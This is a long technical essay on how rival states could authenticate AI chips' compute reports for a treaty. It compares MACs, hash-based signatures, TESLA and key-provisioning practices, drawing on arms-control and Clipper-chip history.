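Suppose that state 1 wants state 2 to accept the message 9. It needs a line whose height at x = 2 is P0(2) + 9 × P1(2). From the published line, it knows that P0(2) + 4 × P1(2) is 83, so it needs 83 + 5 × P1(2). But it knows only that P1 has height 12 at x = 1, and lines through that point can have any height from 0 to 100 at x = 2. The real value, 19, would give 178, which leaves 77 after subtracting 101. A value of 20 would give 82. State 1 has to guess, and its chance of being right is 1 in 101.

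Like the pair in the one-time tag am + b, the lines can safely be used for only one message. A second published line, 48 + 65x for the message 9, would differ from the first by five times P1, so anyone who saw both could work out the two secret lines.

In *New Results on Multi-receiver Authentication Codes*, Safavi-Naini and Wang extended the method to any fixed number of messages, w. Their version needs w + 1 lines, while repeating the original would take 2w. With 256-bit numbers, five years of hourly reports would still take 2.8 megabytes of secret memory in each chip, twice as much as with the am + b tags.

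Two other weaknesses matter more for rival governments. States 1 and 2 together know two points on each line, which is enough to reconstruct both lines and fool state 3. Curves of higher degree withstand more conspirators but require longer tags. The single tag also doesn't prevent split verdicts. Without any key, C can add x − 1 to the published line, changing it to 22 + 31x. The height at x = 1 is still 53, so state 1 accepts, but the height at x = 2 is now 84, so state 2 rejects.

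### Overlapping sets of keys

Another way to shorten the tags is to let states share some keys but not others. The chip holds a pool of ordinary MAC keys and tags each report under every key in the pool. Each state holds a different subset and accepts the report only if all the tags it can check are correct. One state can't fool another that holds at least one key the first lacks.

Safavi-Naini and Wang give an example with eight keys, of which each receiver holds four. There are 70 ways to choose four keys from eight, and no such set contains another, so eight tags serve up to 70 receivers. But if 50 states used this pool, at least 15 pairs of them would hold all eight keys between them, and any of those pairs could conspire to forge reports to everyone.

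Canetti, Garay and colleagues (1999) used this approach for broadcasts to large groups and described it as a midpoint between MACs and digital signatures. The designer decides how many receivers might conspire and makes the pool of keys large enough that their combined keys are unlikely to include every key held by another receiver.

The table compares the three designs, with 16-byte MAC tags and a 256-bit digest of the report for the line method.

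| Design | Tag length, 3 states | Tag length, 50 states | Cheating states withstood | Reports per set of keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | 48 bytes | 800 bytes | All the others | No fixed limit |
| Published line | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | One | One |
| Overlapping sets | 48 bytes | 128 bytes | One | No fixed limit |

For three states, neither alternative saves any space, and both give up protection against conspiracies. Even with 50 states, separate tags would add only about 18 megabits a second to the whole fleet's traffic. The shorter tags were designed for broadcasts to thousands of receivers, and they would be of little use in a treaty among governments.

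### Signatures made from secret keys

Cryptographers have also tried to get the full benefits of signatures, including proof to third parties, from secret keys alone. Some of these schemes are unconditionally secure, meaning no amount of computing power can break them.

Simmons constructed codes of this kind with an arbiter. His smallest example sends one bit, which here could mean that a chip was idle or busy, using eight possible code words:

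1. B secretly picks four words that it will accept, say 1 and 2 for idle and 5 and 6 for busy, and tells the arbiter.
2. The arbiter picks one word of each kind, say 2 and 5, and tells only the chip.
3. If the chip was idle, it sends 2. B accepts the word, and the arbiter will certify it in a dispute.

To pretend that the chip was busy, B has to guess whether the arbiter chose 5 or 6, and it will be wrong half the time. To disown a message later, whoever controls the chip has to send a word that B accepts but the arbiter won't certify, and they have at most a one-in-two chance of doing so. Larger codes make the odds of cheating as small as the designer likes. But the arbiter knows every word the chip might send and could forge any of them. Rival states that trusted an arbiter not to do this could simply give it the MAC keys.

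Roeder, Pass and Schneider (2012), in *Multi-Verifier Signatures*, trace the idea of secret-key signatures to Chaum and Roijakkers. They note that none of the earlier schemes stays secure against an attacker who can see an unlimited number of signatures on messages of their choice. An AI chip could work with a limited number of signatures, but it would again need to store a large amount of secret data.

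Roeder and colleagues dropped unconditional security and used ordinary MACs. In their main scheme, Atomic Signatures, each checker holds several keys, and the signer has all the keys but doesn't know which checker holds which. Each key comes with a row of random numbers. The signer computes a MAC of the message under every key, then solves a system of equations to find a list of values that gives each key's MAC when combined according to that key's row. A checker tests the equations for its own keys. It accepts if all of them hold, rejects if none do, and concludes that an attacker has compromised the signer if only some do.

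This deals with split tags because every equation involves every value in the list. If C changes one value, it almost certainly spoils both A's and B's equations. C can't target B alone because no part of the tag belongs only to B. With three states and 20 keys each, the tag would contain 60 values and take up 960 bytes, which is long but manageable.

The difficulty is the set-up, because someone has to hand out the keys without letting the signer learn who holds which, and whoever does this knows every key. Roeder and colleagues had in mind an operating system distributing keys to its own programs, or an administrator setting up a small group of servers, but rival governments have no equivalent. Even if they had one, an outsider without keys couldn't check anything, and B could still lie about its result.

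### What a joint verdict adds

With separate keys, A knows whether a report is genuine but can't be sure B will say the same. A joint verdict gives all the states one answer to act on together. They might be able to get this more easily by exchanging their separate verdicts.

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, in *Matrix Signatures*, worked out how far MACs alone can go. In their scheme, a group of servers vouch for a message to one another. Applied to four states of which one may lie, it would go roughly like this:

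1. Each state that has accepted a report writes a MAC for each of the four states, using keys that the states share in pairs. Together these form a grid of 16 MACs, or 256 bytes.
2. Anyone who wants to confirm the report shows the grid to all four states. A state admits it if at least two of the MACs addressed to it are correct, because at least one of them must come from an honest state.
3. Each state that admits the grid adds a fresh row of MACs. Three admissions are enough to accept the report, and the fresh rows form a new grid that every honest state will accept later.

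The last step stops a cheat from preparing a grid that passes once and then fails when someone else checks it.

Aiyer and colleagues also proved that any scheme of this general kind needs at least four servers to withstand one liar. Suppose there are only three servers, A, B and C. B tells A that a report is genuine, but C tells A that B called it false. A can't tell whether B gave two different answers or C is lying about what B said. The states can avoid this limit by signing their verdicts with hash-based signatures, which government servers can easily do even if old AI chips can't. B would then have to give everyone the same answer, though that answer could still be a lie.

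Paired seeds and MPC go further by giving each tag a single answer, so C can't damage the tag for B alone. An honest majority can also catch a state that lies during the check. But each state depends on others for every verdict and loses its protection against the other two conspiring.

What a state needs from verification depends on how it plans to use the result, much as Simmons found with nuclear tests. If each state may leave the agreement or respond on its own, it mainly needs to be certain itself, and separate keys give it the strongest assurance at the lowest cost. If penalties require a vote, a state also needs evidence that the others can't easily dispute.

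A new chip could serve both purposes by adding a fourth tag under a key that the states hold jointly, which would bring the tags to 64 bytes in total. A would rely on t_A for its own decisions and use the joint verdict in disputes. If the joint check accepted a report that failed under K_A, A would know that someone had damaged t_A or that B and C had forged the report. With only the joint key, A would have no sign of such a forgery.

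## Use signatures instead of shared secrets

A joint tag settles disputes only if the states keep one of the shared-key designs running to check it. A digital signature needs no jointly run system, and if C damages the copy it sends to B, A can forward a good one. It is uncertain whether a signature method can stay secure for as long as a MAC, and whether the chips can run it.

### What the treaty engineers chose

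Engineers who built sensors for arms-control treaties faced the same choice and moved from shared keys to signatures. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1993) describes a Sandia module that could sign about five short messages a second. Signatures had the greatest advantage over shared keys in agreements among many countries, because no recipient could forge the data. If someone tampered with the module, it destroyed its private key and kept signing data with a backup key.

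*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public keys for the treaty's monitoring network and called for authentication at every critical station. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) also recommended signing the commands sent to stations and dividing trust in key management among several parties.

The network follows much of this advice. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a security token at each station generates the key pair, and a certificate authority receives the public key. The international data centre and the national centres all check the signatures, so no country has to rely on the international centre to verify the data. If a signature fails, the international centre ignores the data when it looks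 for explosions.

*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues, 2014) describes how Sandia made the same change with a seal monitor for nuclear material. The monitor sits on a container at a facility whose operator the inspectors do not trust. Opening the container breaks a loop of optical fibre, and the monitor sends a message through the operator's building.

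| Generation | What changed | Burden it removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff load shared keys by hand into the monitor and the inspectors' computer | None | Two secret keys per monitor also exist outside it, where a thief could copy them |
| 2 | The monitor makes its own key pair and signs | The signing key never leaves the monitor | The operator might swap the public key on its way to the inspectors |
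| 3 | A device that the inspectors control, the signing authority, signs each monitor's public key at set-up | Nobody has to carry public keys to the inspectors' computer | Staff still load an encryption key by hand |
| 4 | The monitor and the inspectors agree on encryption keys over the network | Staff load no secret keys | The inspectors must closely guard the signing authority's key |

Chip reports need no encryption, since every state may read them, so the third generation is the closest model.

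Sandia began with shared keys to save battery power and to keep the electronics simple, since simple parts are easier to inspect for hidden features. Saving that power hardly matters in an AI chip. Simple circuits would still help rivals inspect each other's hardware, but an AI chip is so complicated that simplifying the signing circuit would make inspection only slightly easier.

This record supports signatures in general, but not the elliptic-curve method that the test-ban stations and the later seal monitors use. The December 2026 announcements have put elliptic curves in doubt.

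### Shared keys inside, a signature outside

A gateway can sign data on behalf of sensors. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes one called the Red Box, for sensors that monitor nuclear warheads. The sensors use secret keys to authenticate their data to the box, which confirms that the data came from genuine equipment, signs it and passes it to the host. The host can then review the data and black out sensitive parts before the monitoring state sees it.

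A similar box could serve old AI chips that can compute a MAC but not a modern signature. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, it would hold 3.2 megabytes of keys, check 28 tags a second and sign one list of reports an hour. A hundred boxes would cover the whole fleet.

The gateway is a smaller version of the jointly controlled module, but it has to sit in a worse place, C's own data centre. It must hold the keys of C's own chips, which C would need to hide a training run, whereas a checking module in C's capital can leave those keys out. Breaking into one gateway would expose one cluster rather than ten million chips, but a cluster of 100,000 chips is enough for a forbidden run.

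### A signature made from hashes

If the older public-key methods fail, the states don't have to go back to shared keys. Hash-based signatures need only a hash function that nobody can run backwards. Leslie Lamport's version from the 1970s is the simplest:

1. For each of the 256 bits in a report's digest, the chip picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1. It publishes the hashes of all 512.
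2. To sign, the chip reveals the secret that matches each bit of the digest.
3. A checker hashes the 256 revealed secrets and compares the results with the published list.

To sign a different report, a forger needs at least one secret that the chip has not revealed. But the chip can use each set of secrets for only one report, and the signature is 8,192 bytes long.

Robert Winternitz found a way to sign a whole byte with one secret. The public value is the secret hashed 255 times in a row. To sign the byte 200, the chip hashes the secret 200 times and publishes the result. The checker then hashes that result another 55 times and sees whether it matches the public value.

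Anyone could turn this signature on 200 into a signature on 201 by hashing once more. The chip therefore also signs a checksum, which is the sum of 255 minus each byte of the digest. Raising any byte lowers the checksum, and to sign a lower checksum a forger would have to run a hash chain backwards. A 32-byte digest needs 32 chains and the checksum needs two more, so at 32 bytes per chain the signature is 1,088 bytes.

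### One public key for years of reports

Ralph Merkle's tree turns many one-time keys into a single public key. For four reports, the chip makes four one-time public keys and hashes each to get L1, L2, L3 and L4. It then hashes L1 with L2 to get N12, L3 with L4 to get N34, and N12 with N34 to get the root. The states need only the root in advance.

To sign the third report, the chip sends the one-time signature with L4 and N12. A checker works out L3 from the signature, hashes it with L4 to get N34, hashes N12 with N34, and compares the result with the root. Doubling the number of reports adds only one 32-byte hash to each signature. Sixteen levels give 65,536 signatures, enough for seven and a half years of hourly reports.

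A draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, on small devices covers three standard families of this kind. LMS and XMSS are Merkle trees over Winternitz signatures, and SLH-DSA stacks many trees. The table gives their signature sizes, along with rough hash counts calculated from the standards' parameters. The LMS and XMSS figures are for chips that store the finished tree, which does not have to be secret.

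| Method | Signature | Hashes to make the key | Hashes per signature | Traffic from ten million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, 20 levels | 1,772 bytes | 9 billion | 4,300 | 5 MB/s |
| XMSS, 16 levels | 2,692 bytes | 200 million | 1,500 | 7.5 MB/s |
| SLH-DSA, small version | 7,856 bytes | 290,000 | 2.2 million | 22 MB/s |
| SLH-DSA, fast version | 17,088 bytes | 4,500 | 105,000 | 48 MB/s |

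A data centre could easily handle these signatures. A chip that computes a million hashes a second would take about two seconds to make the small SLH-DSA signature, and it has an hour to do so. Checking a signature takes about 2,100 hashes, so a few processor cores could check those from the whole fleet. The 22 megabytes a second of signature traffic is less than a tenth of what the two-state MPC fallback would need. A state that kept every signature would need another 1.9 terabytes of storage each day, but it could delete most of them once the states had agreed that the reports were genuine.

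The smallest version of the lattice-based standard ML-DSA has signatures of 2,420 bytes. Using it would save some traffic, but the system would then rely on lattices as well as hashes.

### The signature counter

LMS and XMSS require the chip to record which one-time keys it has used. If it signs two different reports with the same key, a forger sees two points on each of that key's hash chains and can compute later points by hashing forward from the earlier one. The forger then tries different random values in the signature until the false report's digest requires only points the forger can compute. By a rough count, this takes tens of billions of tries, which one processor core could finish in a few hours.

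A host state has a strong motive to make a chip reuse a one-time key. C could cut the power just after the chip signs, or copy the memory that holds the counter and later write the old value back. The chip should move the counter forward before it signs, so that a power cut wastes a key instead of repeating it. It also has to keep the counter in memory that C can't rewrite. LMS with 20 levels has over a million one-time keys, enough for about 120 years of hourly reports, so a chip can waste most of them and still have enough.

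SLH-DSA needs no counter. Its public key represents 2^63 small keys under seven layers of trees, and each layer signs the roots of the trees below it. The chip picks a small key pseudorandomly. Each small key can safely sign several messages, so an occasional repeat does no harm. The layers make the signature long. Its 7,856 bytes consist of a 16-byte random value, 2,912 bytes from the small key, seven Winternitz signatures of 560 bytes each, and 1,008 bytes of neighbouring hashes.

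The counter does help rivals who worry, as Simmons's Soviet counterparts did, that authentication data could hide a secret message. Once a chip has published an LMS root, that root fixes every part of its later signatures except one random value. If the treaty set that value by a public rule, such as a hash of the chip's number and the hour, C could confirm that its chips' signatures contained no stolen data. In SLH-DSA, the random value depends on a secret inside the chip, so C can't check it.

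### A MAC assumes hardly any less

Hash-based signatures protect against new cryptographic attacks nearly as well as shared keys do, because HMAC also depends on a hash function. To forge SLH-DSA signatures, an attacker would have to find inputs that produce given SHA-256 hashes, which would be a far worse failure of SHA-256 than any found so far. HMAC might survive such an attack, but few designers would want to depend on that.

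In theory, digital signatures and message authentication codes (MACs) require the same thing, a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build digital signatures. Secure MACs with reusable keys exist only if one-way functions do.

CMAC relies on the cipher AES instead of a hash function, so it would stay secure if SHA-256 were broken. But SLH-DSA also comes in a version that uses a different hash function, SHAKE, and a chip could sign with both versions. The one-time tags am + b don't depend on any problem being hard to solve. They are the only MACs under consideration that are clearly safer than a hash-based signature, but they need megabytes of secret memory in every chip.

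### Release the key afterwards

Using a method called TESLA, a chip can produce a tag without signing anything, and every state can check that tag if it can wait to do so. TESLA uses the same kind of hash chain as the separate-key scheme with hourly keys, but the chip holds the chain, so no state ever knows a key that is still in use.

1. At set-up, the chip builds the chain backwards from a random final key and publishes the first key, K₀.
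2. In hour i, the chip tags its report with Kᵢ.
3. After the hour's deadline, the chip publishes Kᵢ.
4. Every state hashes Kᵢ to confirm that the result is Kᵢ₋₁, then recomputes the tag.

A report needs only a 16-byte tag and a 32-byte key. Five years of hourly keys form a chain of 43,800 hashes, which a chip can recompute from its final key in a fraction of a second.

The European satellite navigation system Galileo uses TESLA to protect receivers against false signals. Each satellite has only about 20 bits a second available for authentication, so an SLH-DSA signature would take 52 minutes to arrive. Each key authenticates the tags in the previous block of data, and an ordinary digital signature authenticates the start of the chain of keys (Fernandez Hernandez, *Galileo OSNMA*, 2025). The service became operational on July 24, 2025, after four years of test broadcasts (Inside GNSS, *Galileo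 Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA*). Users don't have to store any secret keys (EUSPA, *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*).

TESLA depends on accurate timing because anyone can use a key, once it is public, to forge the messages it protected. A Galileo receiver needs an outside clock accurate to between 30 and 300 seconds. If its clock is too far behind, an attacker can send it false data tagged with keys the satellites have already released.

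The states can keep their own clocks accurate, but C has physical control of its chips. If C makes a chip's clock run fast, the chip releases Kᵢ before the other states have closed their logs for hour i. C can then write a false report, attach a correct tag and submit it in time.

To avoid this, the states could tell the chip when the hour is over. This is a suggestion for chip reports, not a published protocol. Each state keeps a hash chain, and every chip stores the first value of all three chains. When a state closes its log, it publishes the next value in its chain. The chip checks that value by hashing it, and releases Kᵢ only after receiving valid values from two of the three states. C alone can't trigger an early release, and no single state can block the release, but B and C together could publish their values early and deceive A.

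With TESLA, as with the separate hourly keys, an outsider must have the log before the key is released, whereas a signature remains good evidence at any time. TESLA suits links that are too slow for long signatures. Data centre links are fast enough, so the chips might as well sign their logs.

### Chips that are already installed

The case for shared keys is strongest for installed chips whose circuits support only an old signature method. But many of these chips could compute hash-based signatures in firmware, because these signatures need no special arithmetic, only repeated calls to a hash function. This would require new firmware, but so would paired seeds and separate keys.

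Engineers have already added newer signature schemes to existing hardware. *Bringing Post-Quantum TPM 2.0 to the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfTPM* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a software security module that supports ML-DSA signatures for a small AI computer that Nvidia already sells. The software module runs alongside the one that came with the device.

When a chip starts, code in permanent memory checks the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware. Nobody can change that code, so new firmware can't fix a weakness in this check. In a design from the chipmaker Espressif (2026), the permanent code still checks only a classical signature on the boot program, which then checks the rest of the software with both ML-DSA and an elliptic-curve signature. If an attacker can forge elliptic-curve signatures, they can replace the boot program and remove the ML-DSA check.

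Such a failure would hurt MACs just as badly. If C can load its own firmware into a chip, it can make the chip put a valid tag on a false report, however many states share custody of the key. Split custody would protect an old chip better than a hash-based signature only if the tag comes from fixed circuits that the firmware can't control. In the rare case that a chip has such circuits and already holds a suitable key, it would need no new firmware for plain secret sharing, a joint module or MPC.

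The states also need a way to verify that a new public key belongs to an old chip. The chip could generate a hash-based key pair and sign the new public key once with its factory key. The states would have to do this for every chip before anyone could forge the old signatures, and then record the new public keys in a log that they all sign. Once the log was closed, someone who learned to forge the old signatures could not add another key to it.

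Very small devices are an exception. A battery-powered seal may lack the energy to compute millions of hashes or the memory to hold an 8-kilobyte signature, so a shared key still makes sense for it. An AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second doesn't have these limits.

### What chips could sign with in late 2026

Much of the post-quantum support that chipmakers advertise lets a chip check signatures on its own firmware. A chip report requires the chip to make a signature with a private key that software can't read, which fewer products can do.

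Intel's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Security Readiness* says that Intel processors have had quantum-resistant checks on microcode, their lowest-level software, since 2023, and that Intel promises full support in all new platforms by 2030. Ivezic's *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Altera ships two families of reprogrammable chips that check ML-DSA signatures at start-up. *Securing Edge & Physical AI* (2026) lists a Microchip processor for space missions that does the same.

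The most relevant design for chip reports is Caliptra, an open security block that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. Under the CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, the block measures the chip's firmware and signs the result with a key that it derives from a secret unique to that chip. According to the security company Thales, Caliptra can sign with ML-DSA-87, the strongest form of ML-DSA, as well as with elliptic curves, from version 2.0 onward. The CHIPS Alliance says version 2.1 adds protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or timing. However, the specification does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip's packaging, which a host state with a national laboratory could attempt.

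Nvidia's published designs still rely on elliptic curves. Documentation that Nvidia updated in March 2026 lists the curve P-384 for every component that signs reports in the switches of its GB200 systems. An IETF page shows a P-384 certificate, valid until the end of 2039, that Nvidia uses to sign reference data for one of its network chips. Nvidia also offers a software library, cuPQC, that computes post-quantum ML-DSA signatures and Merkle trees on its GPUs. The library helps a state that has to check millions of signatures, but it doesn't give the GPU a protected signing key, because it runs alongside the owner's other programs. No company appears to have announced an AI accelerator that signs its own reports with a post-quantum method.

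In an interview with Boger in August 2026, Steve Orrin, Intel's federal chief technologist, said that a new feature takes five years to reach the market and that its design is locked about two years before launch. On that timetable, a signing circuit proposed today would arrive around the end of 2031. A treaty that began sooner would have to use new firmware or features already in development, such as Caliptra's. Orrin also said Intel had been adding support for LMS and XMSS to its chips for five generations.

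Mistakes in silicon are also permanent. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, report that their ML-DSA circuit passed the full set of standard tests although it never checked the last numbers in each candidate signature. ML-DSA discards unsuitable candidates and tries again, and the fault showed up only on the fifth attempt. Hash-based signatures have no such loop, so testers have fewer paths to cover. This is a good reason to prefer them for a circuit that rivals must inspect and nobody can repair.

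### Someone has to vouch for each public key

A signature proves only that a report came from whoever holds the matching private key. For the states to know that a particular chip holds it, someone has to certify the chip's public key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that in an Nvidia GPU, a chain of five certificates runs from the key that signs reports to Nvidia's root certificate. Anyone who controls the root could certify a key stored on an ordinary computer and use it to sign reports for a chip that does not exist. Signatures therefore prevent the states that check reports from forging them, but whoever certifies the keys still can.

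Rival governments can at least share that power more easily than they can share a MAC key. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says its ConnectX-9 network chip has spare slots for customers' own certificates. If AI chips had such slots, A, B and C could each certify every chip, and a report would count only if all three certificates were valid.

The states could also keep a common list of the chips' public keys. Each key in the small version of SLH-DSA is 32 bytes, so ten million take up 320 megabytes, as much as the MAC keys would. Because the list is public, each state can hold a full copy and sign a hash of it, and nobody can then add or replace a chip without the others noticing. The list can't prove that each private key exists inside one chip and nowhere else. That depends on what happened when the chip received or generated the key.

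## Who puts the key into the chip, and whether it can be copied

Provisioning means putting a key into a chip and recording it for the checkers. If one state sees the whole key during provisioning, it can forge the chip's reports for as long as the key is in use, even if the key is later divided among custodians. The US government tried to provision keys under divided control in the Clipper chip escrow programme, which Micali and Sidney set out to improve.

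### Two agencies in one vault

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government kept a way to listen in. Each chip had its own 80-bit key. NIST and a division of the Treasury each held one component of it, so investigators needed both agencies to decrypt a call. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes how officials programmed the chips. Smid managed the programme, and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert. The paper lists the programme's safeguards in detail but doesn't assess how well they worked.

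The programming took place in a vault built for classified work. At least one officer from each agency had to be present. If one stepped out, everyone had to leave, and it took officers from both agencies to unlock the vault again. A session went like this:

1. Beforehand, each agency generated a random seed and a second secret, called a key number, on its own computer. Its officers carried them to the vault on floppy disks in sealed, numbered packages.
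2. The officers loaded the disks into a Unix workstation and typed in some arbitrary text.
3. The workstation combined the two key numbers into a key for encrypting the components, so that neither agency could read its components alone.
4. From the seeds and the typed text, it generated two random values for each chip. One became the chip's key, KU, and the other became the first component, KC1. The second component was KC2 = KU ⊕ KC1, so the exclusive-or of the two components gives the key.
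5. A programming device wrote KU into the chip. It could handle about 120 chips an hour.
6. The workstation encrypted the components and wrote them to disks, with four copies for each agency. Each agency's officers took their copies home and divided them between two safes.
7. Before leaving, the officers ran a program that erased the key data. They locked the hard disks in a safe that needed both agencies to open.

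The programme also kept every key off screens and separated people's duties. Escrow officers watched the programming but could not do it themselves, and the people who programmed chips could not serve as escrow officers or investigators.

By March 1994 the agencies held components for 17,000 chips, according to the *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994). Officials planned to automate much of the work but did not yet know whether the agencies could stop sending officers to the vault. At 120 chips an hour, a single programming device running continuously would need nine and a half years to program ten million AI chips.

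Clipper's best-known technical flaw was in a checksum, not in the vault. Each encrypted call carried a data field that investigators needed, and a 16-bit checksum protected it. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could search for a field that was useless to investigators but that the other chip would still accept. The search took about 65,000 attempts, or 42 minutes by Denning and Smid's estimate, which was too slow for phone calls but not for e-mail. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system, which the government had abandoned by 1998.

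### The workstation that held every key

The Unix workstation held every whole key, both components of each, and the key that encrypted the components. Earlier plans also relied on a single machine. Sessions (1993), then director of the FBI, told the White House that officials would take both seeds to one workstation at Mykotronx, the company that made the chip.

*The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993) describes a version of the programming process that used a laptop to program about 300 chips per session. The laptop computed each key from the two seeds and the chip's serial number, then wrote all the whole keys to a third disk for the programming equipment. Anyone who kept both seeds could have recomputed all of that session's keys years later. Denning noted that officials might destroy the laptop afterwards as an extra safeguard.

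Destroying the machine would not reassure a rival state, because the keys could already have left on the disks. Suppose a dishonest machine has to split a chip's key, 1011, between A and B. It encrypts the key under a secret that only A's spies know and gives the result, 0110, to A as A's component. B receives 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. The two components combine to 1011, as they should, and 0110 looks as random as any other component. But A's spies can decrypt 0110 to recover the whole key. Clipper's extra layer of encryption would not have prevented this, because the same workstation applied it.

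Both Clipper agencies belonged to one government, and the NSA had developed the system. Sessions wrote that the procedures had to be flawless and "create a strong perception that it is faultless". That perception was difficult to create even among friendly customers. Oldehoeft reports that industry representatives at the NIST workshop said foreign users wanted their own encryption algorithms and "do not trust ours".

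A, B and C would have even less reason to trust a workstation running a rival's software. The chip can combine the key components itself, so no machine outside it needs to hold the whole key. Alternatively, A, B and C could design a workstation together and pick a copy at random, as with the jointly controlled module.

### Load it, generate it or read it from the silicon

Suppose the states prepare three random pieces for each chip, each known to two of them. A's device loads the piece it shares with B, B's device loads the one it shares with C, and C's device loads the one it shares with A. The chip combines the pieces by exclusive-or to get its key. No state knows all three pieces, but any two together do. Three-state MPC needs this layout, and a chip for the paired-seed design would store the pieces separately instead of combining them. The procedure is an adaptation for chip reports,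 not a published protocol.

The states can test the result by having the chip tag a random message and checking the tag jointly. If the chip ignored a piece of the key, or a state loaded the wrong piece, the tag will be wrong. The chip never has to send out anything secret. It can't hide key bits in its tags, because the key and the report fully determine a correct tag. A doctored chip would need another way to leak its key, such as a hidden radio or small changes in the timing of its reports.

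The pieces of the key are most exposed while they are being loaded into the chip. If they all pass through one test machine, its owner can copy them and compute the key. Each state should therefore plug in its own loading device while the others watch.

The states could also encrypt the pieces in transit, but that usually requires public-key cryptography. *Device Provisioning*, from the open-source security chip project OpenTitan, uses elliptic curves for this. As with two-state MPC, someone who recorded the traffic might be able to read it if the encryption were later broken.

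A chip can generate its own key from electrical noise and give each state a share. *ZTEE*, a post on securing chip supply chains by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, rejects keys generated outside the chip because whoever generates them can keep a copy. Up to ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and delivery. If the chip generates its key only when it reaches its operator, none of those parties has a key to copy.

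That argument is strongest for signatures, because the private key never has to leave the chip. A MAC key must leave in shares, and a doctored chip could hide a copy of the whole key in A's share, just as the workstation could. The noise source might also be fake. Flashbots suggests sampling its output, which would catch a crude fault. But a chip could produce its "random" numbers by encrypting its serial number under a key the designer knows, and those numbers would pass every statistical test.

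A third option is a physical unclonable function, or PUF, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. Each chip produces its own number, which the factory doesn't have to store. Opening the chip should disturb those differences and destroy the number. But to use this number as a shared key, someone has to read it when the states register the chip, and whoever reads it then knows the whole key. Chip Security Notes' *Intel SGX* describes a scheme in which the chip encrypts its PUF key and sends it to a key server, which decrypts it.

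A PUF would be more useful for protecting a key the states had loaded. The chip could encrypt the loaded key with its PUF number, and that number would then never have to leave the chip.

| Method | What the designer could copy | What the factory could copy | What the tester could copy | What the states could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States load pieces | The key, through a hidden leak in the design | The key, by altering the chip | Any pieces that pass through its equipment | A test tag shows that the chip used every piece |
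| Chip generates the key and exports shares | The key, through a predictable generator or a doctored share | The key, by altering the chip | The key, if enough shares pass through its equipment | A test tag shows that the shares fit the key, but not who else knows it |
| States read a PUF | The key, through a hidden leak in the design | The key, by reading the PUF first | The key, if it does the reading | A second reading shows that the number is stable, but not who has already read it |

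Loading the key in pieces is the best of these methods for a MAC key, because nobody outside the chip has to handle the whole key and the test tag confirms that every state contributed.

### What chipmakers ask their customers to trust

One modern counterpart to the Clipper workstation is the server, with an attached HSM, that OpenTitan uses on the factory floor. OpenTitan relies on this server to keep secrets, but not on the factory that makes its chips or the company that packages and tests them. The server generates any secrets loaded into the chip from outside, and could keep copies. When the chip generates its own secrets, the server only signs the certificate for its public key, so whoever controls the server can't copy the private key but can still certify a false chip. The design also assumes that the factory and the testing company do not collude to defeat the step that authenticates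 each chip. States B and C would have little reason to believe this if both companies were in state A.

Intel's SGX, a feature that runs programs in protected areas of a processor, uses two root keys. Intel generates one at an offline facility and keeps a copy so that it can recognise its own processors, according to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*. Intel says it removes all traces of the other from its systems after burning it into the processor, but customers cannot confirm this.

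According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, Nvidia burns the H100's private key into the chip's fuses, tiny links that can be set only once. A rival government can't tell whether anyone kept a copy of this key either. For some of its network switches, Nvidia gives each manufacturing facility its own authority to certify devices, so a rival would have to trust every facility as well as the holder of the root certificate.

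The open security block Caliptra gives chipmakers three ways to create a device's secret: the chip can generate it, an outside module can supply it, or the chip can combine a value from each. The CHIPS Alliance leaves the choice to the manufacturer. It calls security during manufacturing critical but puts it outside the specification. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, debugging access is open when the factory loads the secret, so it is important to know who operates the test equipment.

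Caliptra has a partial remedy if someone copied the chip's secret before delivery. The owner can permanently add up to two 16-byte random values, which the chip mixes with its original secret to derive a new identity. A, B and C could each contribute to these values, so someone with only the factory's copy could not compute the new signing key.

The CHIPS Alliance warns that a thief with the old secret could still impersonate the chip while the owner registers its new identity, so the owner can't rely solely on a certificate signed with the old key. The same problem would arise if existing AI chips used their factory keys to sign new hash-based keys. Inspectors from all three states would have to connect to each chip in person, or at least ensure that nobody could substitute a different key on the way.

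### One chip in a thousand

A doctored chip can defeat any of these methods, so the states also have to monitor chip production. Aarne and Petrie propose that manufacturing equipment make only the agreed design unless an international representative authorises a change. Cameras and staff from each major bloc would watch the production line. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor, and a random draw would decide which laboratory tested which chip. Another draw would assign finished devices to customers, so a state that had slipped in a doctored batch could not arrange to buy it.

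Inspectors would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for thorough testing. They would attack its software, check that it disables itself when someone tampers with it, and compare detailed images of the chip with the design. If inspectors sample a fraction p of all devices and n of those devices are altered, the chance of picking at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote calls the formula the chance of picking none, but their conclusion is correct.)

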